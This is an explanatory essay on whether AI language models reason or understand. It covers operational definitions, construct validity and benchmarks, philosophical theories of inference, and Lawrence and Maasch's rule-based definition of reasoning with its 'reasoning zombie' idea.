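# Defining reasoning and understanding in AI systems, and inferring them from behaviour

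## What is an operational definition, and why does it matter here?

Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems reason or understand anything. The dispute now mainly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is no longer about results. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Other mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). People who accept such proofs still disagree about whether the process behind them should be called "reasoning".

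Some of the disagreement about whether AI systems reason or understand is about facts, because researchers only partly know what goes on inside these models. Some of it is about words, and here an operational definition can help. It specifies which observations or procedures decide whether a term applies. One example is "You are fluent in French if you pass this exam." Anybody can apply this definition, but they can also object that a person might pass the exam without being fluent. Much of the debate about machines follows the same pattern, with some people proposing a test and others objecting that a system might pass it without reasoning or understanding.

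### Language models, and two views of what they do

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections. An automatic procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections over a very large number of examples until the network predicts text well. After this initial training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next one, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. To produce a whole answer, a program repeatedly adds a likely token to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence.

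A system with this history may be able to reason, even though it was first trained to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that such a system only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. That argument leaves out the later training, and a training goal is not a full description of what a system does. A network might come to predict the next line of a calculation by doing the calculation. We would have to study a particular network to find out whether it does this.

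In 2022 researchers noticed that language models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Since 2024, when OpenAI released o1, developers have also trained models to write this text without a special prompt, and these are called reasoning models. The chain of thought becomes part of the input from which the model computes its answer, but it may not accurately record how the model reached that answer, and many researchers doubt that it does.

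Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) interviews people on both sides of the debate over AI reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck works at OpenAI, whose model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. He thinks "the model is reasoning like a human would", and he dismissed the best-known experiments against AI reasoning as the result of a training quirk in models now obsolete. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, admires the same result but thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning that they have absorbed so many written-out solutions that they can piece together a plausible new one, which something else can then check. He suspects that most of the time they have not learned the general procedure that the steps appear to follow.

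Experiments could in principle settle part of this, since a general procedure should work on cases unlike anything in the training text. But even if the results supported Kambhampati, a defender of the models could still reply that combining known arguments into a new and correct proof is a good part of what mathematicians do, and that this counts as reasoning. Further experiments could not settle that disagreement, and the two sides would have to say what they mean by "reasoning".

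### Operationalism and the objection to it

In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that concepts should be defined by measurements. His laboratory at Harvard produced pressures so high that every known gauge broke down, so he had to work out what a statement about pressure meant when nobody could measure it. He had also learned from Einstein that "these two distant events happened at the same time" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to judge it. Bridgman concluded that any concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a doctrine philosophers call operationalism.

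Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a goalpost with a ruler, but we get the distance to the moon from the time light takes to go there and back. Because these are different operations, Bridgman held that they define, strictly speaking, different concepts. He allowed the concepts to share a name provided the operations give the same numbers wherever both can be used. Psychologists took up the idea eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, operationalised hunger as the time since the last feeding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Tolman chose this definition because he needed something he could control in an experiment, and he did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

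AI research uses operational definitions in much the same way, though usually without discussing the philosophy behind them. Its standard tool is the benchmark, a set of test items with a rule for scoring them. One widely used benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school maths word problems. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues separate what it is meant to measure ("multi-step mathematical reasoning") from the task (short answers to the problems) and the score (an exact match with the correct answer). Developers announce new models with lists of such scores, so in practice "reasoning" often comes to mean answer accuracy, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). They add that accuracy can vary sharply between closely related tasks. Some of that variation may only reflect differences in difficulty, but Bridgman would still have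 wanted the tests to agree before using the word "reasoning" for what they all measure.

The standard objection to operationalism is that no measuring procedure captures everything we mean by a concept. Suppose two rats last ate six hours ago, and one has spent the time running in a wheel. If hunger is defined as time since feeding, as Tolman defined it, the rats are equally hungry, which almost nobody believes. The definition also makes it impossible to question whether the measure is valid. If hunger is time since feeding, then time since feeding cannot be a poor measure of hunger. In the same way, if reasoning is defined as a high score on GSM8K, nobody can ask whether GSM8K is a good test of reasoning, which is what people want to know. The philosopher Carl Hempel added the practical objection that a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with endless concepts of length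 and temperature, and no simple theory connecting them.

Bridgman later conceded that his slogan went too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a more modest practice survived, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s. A researcher uses an operational definition to specify provisionally which observations will count as signs of the thing under study. The concept keeps the rest of its meaning, and the researcher can replace the definition when a better one turns up.

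### Constructs and construct validity

If a concept means more than its test, someone has to show that the test measures it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to do this. It defines a construct as an attribute that we assume people have and that we assume affects their test results, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. We can't observe a construct directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

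Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. So the tester looks for results on which the two readings differ. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims. Then the ambition reading looks weak. The support for the anxiety reading comes from a network of expected connections, not from any single result, and Cronbach and Meehl held that even a good network never proves that the construct is the correct one.

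They also describe how people can come to trust a measure more than the judgement it was first checked against. People first told hot from cold by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer proved more consistent, different observers got the same readings from it, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands, so nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Our present sense of what looks like reasoning may likewise be a starting point that later measures will correct. However, no theory of reasoning is nearly as well established as the kinetic theory of heat.

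Benchmark makers follow only part of this discipline. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024, of which 18.5 per cent concerned reasoning. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and that figure includes authors who merely suggested that their design fitted users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between pairs of reviewers on a sample of the articles was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Bean and colleagues also show how an innocent design choice can weaken a test, using the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's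 score on it is a poor guide to how the model will do with larger numbers.

### When the facts are agreed and the verdict is not

Behaviour can constitute a capacity or only be evidence of it, and a driving test illustrates the difference. Passing the test meets the practical requirement for a licence by definition, but it is only evidence that the candidate can drive safely. Someone who has rehearsed the examiner's usual routes may pass and then be unable to cope on a motorway in the rain.

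For machines, people often don't specify which of the two they mean. Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Machine understanding* with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a stored table of times and observed distances. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics, using *d* = ½*gt*². The formula ignores air resistance, and on one assessment EQUATION gets 76 per cent of the answers right, against 83 per cent for LOOK-UP. One scientist, Dr Benchmark, holds that performance at least partly constitutes understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A colleague, Dr Decode, treats performance only as indirect evidence of understanding, and thinks EQUATION has the deeper understanding because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

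The two scientists have the same scores and the same knowledge of how each program works. A wider assessment might persuade Dr Benchmark to agree with Dr Decode about the winner, since a finite table has no entry for most times and the formula covers them all. But their reasons would still differ, because Dr Benchmark would be counting the extra correct answers, while Dr Decode relied on the formula from the beginning. The same disagreement underlies the long argument over Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation alone.

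Cronbach and Meehl had already noticed that evidence can divide people in this way. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, and another also counts repressed hostility, the same finding can convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. A current example is the word "proof". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede require a proof to be something that people can share and follow, and above all something that gives them understanding. By that definition, the computer-checked result of November 2026 is not a proof. A mathematician who defines a proof as a valid derivation can agree with them about every line of the result and still conclude that it is one.

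Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between performance, what a system does on a given task, and competence, the underlying capacity that the task is meant to reveal. A model may succeed without the competence because the test items were in its training text, or because it has learned a shortcut, a surface pattern that happens to go with the right answers. It may also fail despite having the competence. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues demand a particular output format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as defeasible evidence, which later findings can overturn. Dr Benchmark needs this distinction too, because even if understanding consists in a broad range of successful behaviour, any one assessment samples only a little of it.

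### Names, and what depends on them

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues were settling such questions by the way they named things. His example was a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Until the programmer shows that the loop does some part of what understanding involves, the name begs the question, and the programmer is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone still found the claim of understanding convincing.

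Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to benchmarks. Researchers gave their tests names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", machines outscored the human participants, and newspapers announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the abilities they were named after, and many allowed shortcuts. Quanta Magazine points out that the terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" may mislead in the same way. An operational definition only partly solves this problem. A researcher may carefully define reasoning as accuracy on a certain set of problems, but if the result is then described only as "reasoning", readers will assume it covers everything else the word ordinarily means.

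Bubeck says in the Quanta Magazine essay that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away, which is roughly the view that none of this matters as long as the systems work. His case is strong when the output is a proof that a computer can check line by line, because the check does not depend on where the proof came from. Most uses of AI have no such check. A hospital considering a diagnostic system knows how the system scored on past cases and has to judge how it will do on the next patient, who may differ from all of them. That judgement depends on what the score measured. Chen and colleagues note that people often discover a system's limits only after a serious failure in use, and they cite errors in health care and in legal decisions.

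In the same essay, Mitchell says she cares about the process because of trust. She wants right answers that come about for the right reasons, and not only in fields where someone can verify them. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. That is easier to test than "reasoning", though a tester would still have to decide how many cases the system must handle correctly, and how unfamiliar they must be, for it to count as reliable.

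## What do philosophers count as reasoning?

Philosophers usually begin their accounts of reasoning with an everyday inference much simpler than a proof. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) describes someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the street is wet, so she concludes that the street is wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens: from "if P then Q" and "P", conclude "Q".

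Any current language model can complete the pattern. Nearly everyone agrees that the person in the example has reasoned, or "inferred" (most of these philosophers use the two words interchangeably). But the philosophers disagree about what made the person's thinking reasoning, rather than just one thought triggering another, and so they disagree about what a machine would need to reason.

### The Taking Condition

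Boghossian first rejects two simple answers. The person doesn't count as inferring just because she thought about rain and then about a wet street, since unconnected thoughts follow one another all the time. It is also not enough that the earlier thoughts caused the later one. Boghossian imagines a depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The depressive is not inferring the suffering from the fun.

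Boghossian argues that this is not reasoning because the man does not regard his fun as any support for the conclusion. Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person infers a conclusion from some premises only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it because of this. In the rain example, she must take the rain and the conditional ("if it rained, the street is wet") to support the conclusion that the street is wet, and she must believe the conclusion for that reason. She may be wrong about the support, since people can reason badly. Boghossian means the condition to cover conscious, voluntary reasoning, however quick, but not automatic processes such as seeing that one object is further away than another.

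The condition also explains why a mathematician should worry on learning that an argument's premises could be true and its conclusion false, but a scientist generalising from data need not. The scientist took the data to show only that the conclusion was likely.

To meet this condition, a language model would need beliefs, or something close to them, and philosophers disagree about whether models have any. Millière and Buckner point out that if models have none, they cannot reason in this sense, however good their answers are. Wright (2012) suggests separating inference from coming to believe a conclusion, which may make the requirement a little easier to meet. Somebody can suppose for the sake of argument that it rained, and work out that the street would be wet, without believing either. But supposing is also a state of mind, and a sceptic could doubt that models do it.

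Behaviour might be evidence that a model met the condition, but it could not prove it. Boghossian argues that the reasons a person would give if asked may be very good evidence of her actual reasons, but that her answer cannot make them her reasons, because they must have played a part when she drew the conclusion. Such answers are weaker evidence for a language model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves. It would probably write "because it rained" whether or not the rain had played a part in its conclusion.

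Boghossian also quotes Philip Pettit, who argued in 2007 that robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether one claim follows from another and adjust their beliefs to the answer. At the time, this described a visible difference between people and machines. Reasoning models now routinely write such questions in their chains of thought and correct themselves afterwards, so anyone who uses Pettit's test today has to explain what asking oneself a question involves beyond producing the words.

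### Carroll's tortoise

"Taking" is hard to define. The obvious definition, that the person believes her premises support her conclusion, has a problem that Lewis Carroll showed in a short dialogue published in 1895. In it, Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. With the rain example in place of Carroll's, the dialogue goes as follows.

The tortoise accepts (1) that it rained and (2) that if it rained, the street is wet. It does not yet accept that if (1) and (2) are true, the street is wet. Achilles asks it to accept that too, and writes it down as (3). The tortoise agrees, but it does not yet accept that if (1), (2) and (3) are true, the street is wet, so Achilles adds that as (4). He can keep adding premises forever without the tortoise concluding that the street is wet.

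The usual lesson is that whatever moves a reasoner from premises to conclusion can't be another premise. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, the reasoner will need a further belief to connect that belief to the others. Boghossian considers replying that the belief stays in the background and isn't a premise. But then he would have to explain what makes a conclusion based on one belief and not another, which is what a theory of inference was supposed to explain.

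So philosophers have looked for something less than a belief to connect premises and conclusion. Melis (2026) surveys the proposals in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*. Boghossian later appealed to intuitions, in which it simply strikes the person that the conclusion follows. Others have proposed a special attitude found only in inference, or a state halfway between explicit belief and blind mechanism. Melis doubts that these help, and cites an objection by the philosopher Eric Marcus. If a step is legitimate only once the person has accepted the connection between premises and conclusion, then that acceptance must also be justified, whatever we call it, and the regress begins.

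Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, argues that taking premises to support a conclusion is a feeling. People have a sense of whether their thinking is going well, as when they feel sure they know a name before they can recall it. If a step of reasoning feels right, the person takes the premises to support the conclusion without making a further claim that would need support.

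Melis develops this idea and adds that the person must not be disposed to draw the same conclusion from anything at all. For example, Sam, who hates Real Madrid, hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real lost. The two teams did play each other that day, but Sam would have reached the same conclusion from almost any news, so she has not inferred it from Barcelona's win. Melis also describes experiments as evidence that such feelings can guide behaviour. In these, people and animals sort images as dense or sparse, and get a reward for a right answer and a time-out for a wrong one. When they can also skip an image, they do so selectively on borderline cases.

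A language model could have a rough counterpart of this, an internal signal of confidence that affects whether it draws the conclusion. Letting the model skip questions would give some evidence of such a signal, but would not show whether the model felt anything. We would need a further argument to show that an unfelt signal is enough on Shea's account.

Other philosophers avoid the regress by denying that taking is a separate state. In *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference*, Blake-Turner (2020) argues that by inferring, a person commits herself to the claim that the premises support the conclusion. Wright drops the Taking Condition altogether. Melis worries that without it, inference may look like something that happens to us, when we treat it as something people do and criticise them for doing badly.

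### Broome and the application of rules

John Broome (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, objects that the Taking Condition does not fit reasoning about what to do. Suppose someone intends to keep her feet dry, sees that she must wear boots to do so, and forms the intention to wear them. She has reasoned, but she has not treated "my feet will be dry" as support for "I will wear boots".

Broome holds that reasoning is an operation on the contents of attitudes. An attitude is a state such as believing or intending, and its content is what is believed or intended. A reasoner says to herself the contents of the attitudes she starts from, applies a rule to them to construct a conclusion, and so acquires a new attitude with that conclusion as its content. For example, she says to herself that it rained and that if it rained the street is wet, applies modus ponens, and comes to believe that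 the street is wet. Broome contrasts this with a "jogging model", in which reciting the premises merely jogs the mind and an automatic process supplies the conclusion. He thinks the reasoner is active throughout.

Boghossian thinks it too restrictive to require that people say their premises to themselves, but he sees much in favour of explaining reasoning in terms of rules. Anyone who can draw the rain inference can also draw this one: if *x* is a Malament–Hogarth space-time, then *x* has no Cauchy surface; *x* is a Malament–Hogarth space-time; so *x* has no Cauchy surface. Hardly any of us know what these things are, but we can still draw the conclusion. The natural explanation is that we have one general rule and did not learn the two inferences separately.

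The difficulty is explaining how following a rule differs from happening to act in line with it. Boghossian's example is a rule to answer every email as soon as it arrives. To follow it, a person seems to need to understand the rule, notice that an email has come, and infer that they have to answer it. If every inference requires following a rule, and following a rule always requires an inference, nobody can begin to do either. Boghossian also rejects the suggestion that following a rule is just a disposition to conform to it, because the rule is supposed to explain why we have the disposition. He ends by treating rule-following as something that cannot be analysed, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is.

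If Boghossian is right about that, nobody could turn his account into an operational definition of reasoning, because nobody could say what to look for. We might still recognise reasoning in ourselves and assume it in other people, but we would have little basis for judging whether a machine built quite differently from us can reason.

Broome's account is more definite, and a reasoning model's chain of thought looks rather like the process he describes. The model writes out premises and then a conclusion that follows from them. For this to count as reasoning on his account, the model would also need to have the attitudes and apply the rule. The written premises might instead only cause the network to produce a likely next sentence. The text could be identical in both cases, so we could not tell which had happened by reading it.

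### Computation that ignores the subject matter

Many philosophers and psychologists think that these accounts over-intellectualise reasoning, requiring so much sophistication that they exclude obvious cases. One of Boghossian's own examples is a boy, Luke, playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. Luke may have no concept of a premise, or of one claim supporting another. In a later paper, Boghossian grants that even when an adult draws the rain inference, there seems to be no separate taking state, because the conclusion comes at once.

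Adults also seem to reason without being aware of it. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) cites an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds. Then "*p*" flashed for a twentieth of a second between masking images, too briefly for them to notice. This made them more ready to respond to "*q*". When "*q*" was flashed instead, they were no more ready to respond to "*p*". This one-way effect fits modus ponens better than a mere association between the two, which should have worked in both directions.

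If reasoning doesn't need a reflective person, something else has to distinguish it from association. Shea draws a useful distinction in another paper, *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. A computation is content-specific if its correctness depends on the particular things it is about, and non-content-specific if it uses the same procedure whatever it is about. Millière and Buckner give the example of a language model that has learned to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which is content-specific. A system could get from rain to wet streets in the same way, because the two often occur together in text, but that wouldn't help it with Malament–Hogarth space-times. A non-content-specific procedure would match the "if" part of a conditional against the other premise and then output the "then" part, whether the conditional was about rain or space-times.

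Shea describes a basic neural network as a large collection of dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs. He thinks this is a good model of what people do automatically, but that human-like AI needs more. He argues that conceptual reasoning in people combines this kind of computation with another.

The distinction does not fully define reasoning, because a pocket calculator adds any two numbers by the same procedure and few people would say that it reasons. But many sceptics about language models seem to have something like this distinction in mind when they say that the models only match patterns. A model would meet their objection only if it reached its conclusions by a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject.

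Behaviour is more informative here than it was for the Taking Condition. A tester can replace the rain and the street with invented words, and a model that still draws the right conclusion is not relying on having read about wet streets. It might still be relying on many patterns that are each somewhat general, and a finite set of questions can't rule out all of them. Failure is not conclusive either. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and we infer from this only that something else can interfere with their general procedure, not that they lack one.

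### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want an account of inference that psychologists can use and that covers unconscious inference. Their central notion is the bare inferential transition, which amounts to computation that is not content-specific and that meets two further requirements.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require the states involved in an inference to have a language-like format. The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has proper parts, its words, and cutting it into pieces like "Bana" and "nas a" gives nothing meaningful. A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere, and each piece will still show some of the banana. They also require the inference to follow a logical rule. An engineer could build a system that always goes straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not call that step an inference, because the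 system is following a rule about rain, not a rule of logic.

Under their full definition, a transition from state A to state B is inferential if and only if it meets three conditions: (1) both states have this language-like format; (2) the system's architecture includes a rule, and the structure of the two states makes A fit its "if" part and B fit its "then" part; and (3) nothing else intervenes to produce B. In the rain case, A is the two premises and B is the conclusion. Saying that the architecture includes a rule means that whenever the system forms a state that fits the "if" part, it will then form one that fits the "then" part, unless something such as a memory limit or an injury prevents it. The system does not have to represent or believe the rule, so Achilles has no further premise to write down and the regress does not start.

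Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe a richer kind of inference. They call a transition rich if the person is disposed to endorse it, by thinking "it rained, therefore the street is wet". They imagine a logician who believes on theoretical grounds that modus ponens is invalid, but whose mind still follows it. When she thinks about the rain, she arrives at the thought that the street is wet, though she would not endorse the step. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, holds that nobody can rationally draw an inference while judging it to be bad. On this view, the logician is either irrational or not really inferring.

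Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish bare inference from association by how each can be changed. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that an elaborate prank had fooled her, will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Evidence does not break an association, which is weakened instead by repeated experience of one thing without the other.

A tester could adapt this to a language model by adding to the prompt that the street now has a roof and checking whether the model still concludes that the street is wet. The result would be hard to interpret, because the contrast comes from studies of conditioning in animals, and a language model may have learned patterns complicated enough to include roofs.

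Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explicitly distinguish having a rule from conforming to it. A mind could have modus ponens in its architecture but conform to it only a small part of the time because of systematic errors, and another could be disposed to conform to it without having it. On their account, neither a high score nor a low one establishes whether a model reasons, so an investigator would have to find out how the model works. A model's inputs and outputs are sentences, but in between it processes lists of numbers. To meet the format requirement, those lists would need to have parts that function as words do, and the processing would have to respond to how the parts are arranged. A rule acquired in training would presumably count, since the definition concerns how a system operates and not who designed it.

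The account is strict in ways that not everyone will accept. If someone goes from "the apple is red" to "the apple is coloured" without using the thought that red things are coloured, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count the step as an association rather than an inference. The account also requires a language-like format, so working out the way home from a mental map doesn't count as inference either.

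### Inference in animals, and the charge of letting association in

The strongest case for dropping the language-like format comes from animals. Melis describes a 2004 experiment with great apes by the psychologist Josep Call. The experimenter shows an ape two empty cups, hides them behind a screen, and puts food in one. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows the ape which cup is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other cup. This looks like the inference "it is in A or B; it is not in A; so it is in B". An ape might do this by updating a mental picture rather than by using anything like sentences, but Melis argues that it would still be revising its view of the world in response to evidence, much as people do.

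Cameron Buckner has proposed a "lower bound" for inference that is meant to include such animals. As Millière and Buckner explain it, the thinker's representations can be maps or models, and its rules need not be logical. The thinker can infer by judging that a situation resembles others of a certain kind, using rules of thumb that work well in its surroundings. An animal that has heard rain all night could treat the path outside as slippery because this morning resembles earlier wet mornings in relevant ways. It would not need to think "if it rained, the path is wet".

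A language model would reason in this minimal sense only if generalisable procedures guided the changes in its internal states and responded to how those states are structured. Activating memorised pairs of inputs and outputs would not be enough. This is the easiest requirement so far for a model to meet, and good performance on varied and unfamiliar problems would be fairly strong evidence, though not proof, that a model meets it.

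The objection to permissive accounts is that they count mere association as reasoning, and the two-cup task shows how easily this can happen. *Demonstrating inferential reasoning through behavioural choices* tests the hypothesis that animals pass the task by responding to each cup independently. Such an animal would avoid the cup it has seen to be empty and go to the other without concluding that the food must be there. Psychologists who study animals try to rule out such explanations by looking for success on the first trial, since associations usually build up gradually. They also check whether the animal does better when the clue is causally connected to the food than when it is arbitrary. Melis notes that they treat each of these results as sufficient for inference but neither as necessary, so in effect they are using operational definitions. The first-trial test is hard to apply to a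 language model, which may have been trained on thousands of similar problems.

Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, go further than Buckner, defining an inference as a transition between representations that can be assessed as more or less rational, given what matters to the organism. Their definition requires neither consciousness nor language, and they allow that some artificial systems may make inferences. They reject the objection that this confuses inference with association, arguing that there is no sharp line between the two. They place transitions on a continuum from mere causation to conscious argument, and hold that researchers can say roughly where a particular one falls.

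That may well be true of nature, and Laukaityte and Colombo can fairly say that their definition matches how many scientists already use the word. The definition is less useful for the dispute about AI. An organism's needs make some transitions better for it than others, and it is unclear what would do this for a language model. If we ignore this difficulty, almost any network that represents something will be somewhere on the continuum. Kambhampati could then agree that language models make inferences and still say they are doing approximate retrieval.

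## Can reasoning be defined precisely enough to check for it in a machine?

The philosophers' accounts give an engineer little to check. Lawrence and Maasch (2026) propose a definition for computer scientists in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, which they presented in July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They complain that researchers claim to have measured or improved a model's reasoning without defining the word, so nobody can say whether the tests measure it. They state their own definition in mathematical notation and include a short program that implements it. They don't insist that everyone adopt it, and they leave open whether today's reasoning models satisfy it.

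### States, rules and selectors

Lawrence and Maasch describe reasoning as a process that moves through a series of states. The state at step *t* is Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩, where B is the beliefs, which are usually the results of earlier steps, E is the evidence, which comes from outside, and R is the set of rules available. They count any result of an earlier step as a belief, so they avoid the argument about whether machines have beliefs as people do.

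The rules are of two kinds. A local rule takes the beliefs and evidence and returns new beliefs. A meta rule takes the rules themselves, together with the beliefs and evidence, and returns new rules. Lawrence and Maasch write one step as two applications, the first of a local rule *r* and the second of a meta rule *m*:

Bₜ = *r*(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

Rₜ = *m*(Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ)

Both rules must come from the previous set, Rₜ₋₁. Either may be an identity rule, which changes nothing. A programmer can supply the rules, or the system can learn them from data. Almost anything can be a rule, including a theorem, a statistical formula or a policy for choosing moves in a game.

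A selector chooses which rule to apply. Lawrence and Maasch treat selectors as part of the reasoner, not part of the reasoning itself. The reasoner is the goal-directed system that carries out the reasoning, and it may also have a stopping rule and a way of recording its steps.

Suppose the person who remembers that it rained starts with the identity rules, one local rule ("if it rained, believe that the street is wet") and one meta rule ("if you learn of an exception to a rule, write it into the rule").

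At step 1 her evidence is that it rained. Her selector picks the local rule, and she comes to believe the street is wet. Her rules stay the same. At step 2 a neighbour tells her that the street now has a roof. Her belief stays the same, but her selector picks the meta rule, which changes the local rule to "if it rained, believe that the street is wet, unless it has a roof, in which case believe that it is dry". At step 3 there is no new evidence. She applies the amended rule and comes to believe the street is dry. Another round would change nothing, so she stops.

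A step is valid if and only if it results from applying one of the available rules to the contents of the state. The system must apply the rule exactly, or in Lawrence and Maasch's words, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A step is sound if it is valid and everything it relies on is true. All three steps in the example are valid, but if the neighbour was joking, the last one is unsound. If the woman had forgotten her amended rule and guessed that the street was dry, she would not have been reasoning, even if her guess was right.

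Reasoning can be defined exactly even when it deals with uncertainty. Bayes' rule, for example, is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, and someone who applies it correctly reasons validly even if their starting probability was badly wrong.

### The reasoning zombie

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imagined being that behaves as if it were conscious but has no experiences. Lawrence and Maasch adapt the idea to reasoning in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (2025), a longer version of their paper. A reasoning zombie behaves on the surface like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that valid reasoning requires. It may have memorised its answers, guessed them, or picked up on an irrelevant cue, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

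Lawrence and Maasch regard a perfect zombie, which would behave exactly like a reasoner in every circumstance, as purely theoretical. They think imperfect zombies already exist and that investigators can often tell them from reasoners. They draw the same distinction in their conference slides, but use the term "superficial emulation" instead of "zombie".

Lawrence and Maasch argue that if zombies are possible, neither accurate answers nor a convincing chain of thought is sufficient evidence of reasoning, since a zombie could produce both. On their definition, accuracy is not necessary for reasoning either, because someone who exactly applies good rules to false evidence reasons validly but may reach a false conclusion. A benchmark that scores only answers could therefore pass a system that does not reason or fail one that does.

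Their checklist for researchers is more demanding. A researcher should state the rules, say where they came from, and show that each new belief results from applying them exactly. If there is no proof, the researcher should offer a hypothesis about what produces the beliefs.

Checking whether a system meets the definition is feasible for an ordinary program, because the rules are in the code, but mostly not yet for a neural network. On a workshop poster, Lawrence and Maasch list as open questions whether a network's parameters can store rules, how to locate them, and what would ensure that the network applies them exactly. They consider the definition operational partly because they have implemented it in Python. The implementation shows that it is possible to build a system that satisfies the definition, but finding out whether an existing network satisfies it is much harder.

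One way around the difficulty is for a network to write a program that a computer then runs, so that the exactness comes from outside the network. Similarly, a language model could propose the steps of a proof, and Lean, a widely used proof-checking program, could carry them out. The model would then be the selector, and the model and Lean together would be reasoning. Kambhampati thinks that models retrieve plausible solutions for something else to check, so he could accept this description without granting that the model reasons by itself.

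### Random choices and look-up tables

The definition admits some odd cases. Lawrence and Maasch hold that validity does not depend on how the selector chooses rules, so a process is still valid if the selector chooses at random, chooses with hostile intent, or always picks the identity rule. A program that applies random but correct steps of algebra is therefore reasoning, even if it never reaches a result anyone wanted. In support, they quote Broome, who holds that correct reasoning is reasoning that rationality permits, not reasoning that it requires.

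This is defensible for single steps, since each line of the random algebra does follow from the one before. But people admire mathematicians in large part for how they choose their steps, and Lawrence and Maasch themselves say that intelligence and creativity may come in at that selection. Knowing that a model's steps were valid would do little to help someone decide whether to trust it with a research problem.

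Look-up tables are a harder case. The paper's closest example is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that consults a table for its next action at every step. Lawrence and Maasch count this as reasoning. They also grant that a program which answers "4" to every question "vacuously" meets the standard. By the same logic, the LOOK-UP program from the falling-objects example must count too, because it exactly follows its rule of finding the time in its table and reporting the distance beside it. Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds conversations by finding stored replies, would also qualify. This is awkward because memorisation was one of the things zombies were supposed to do instead of reasoning.

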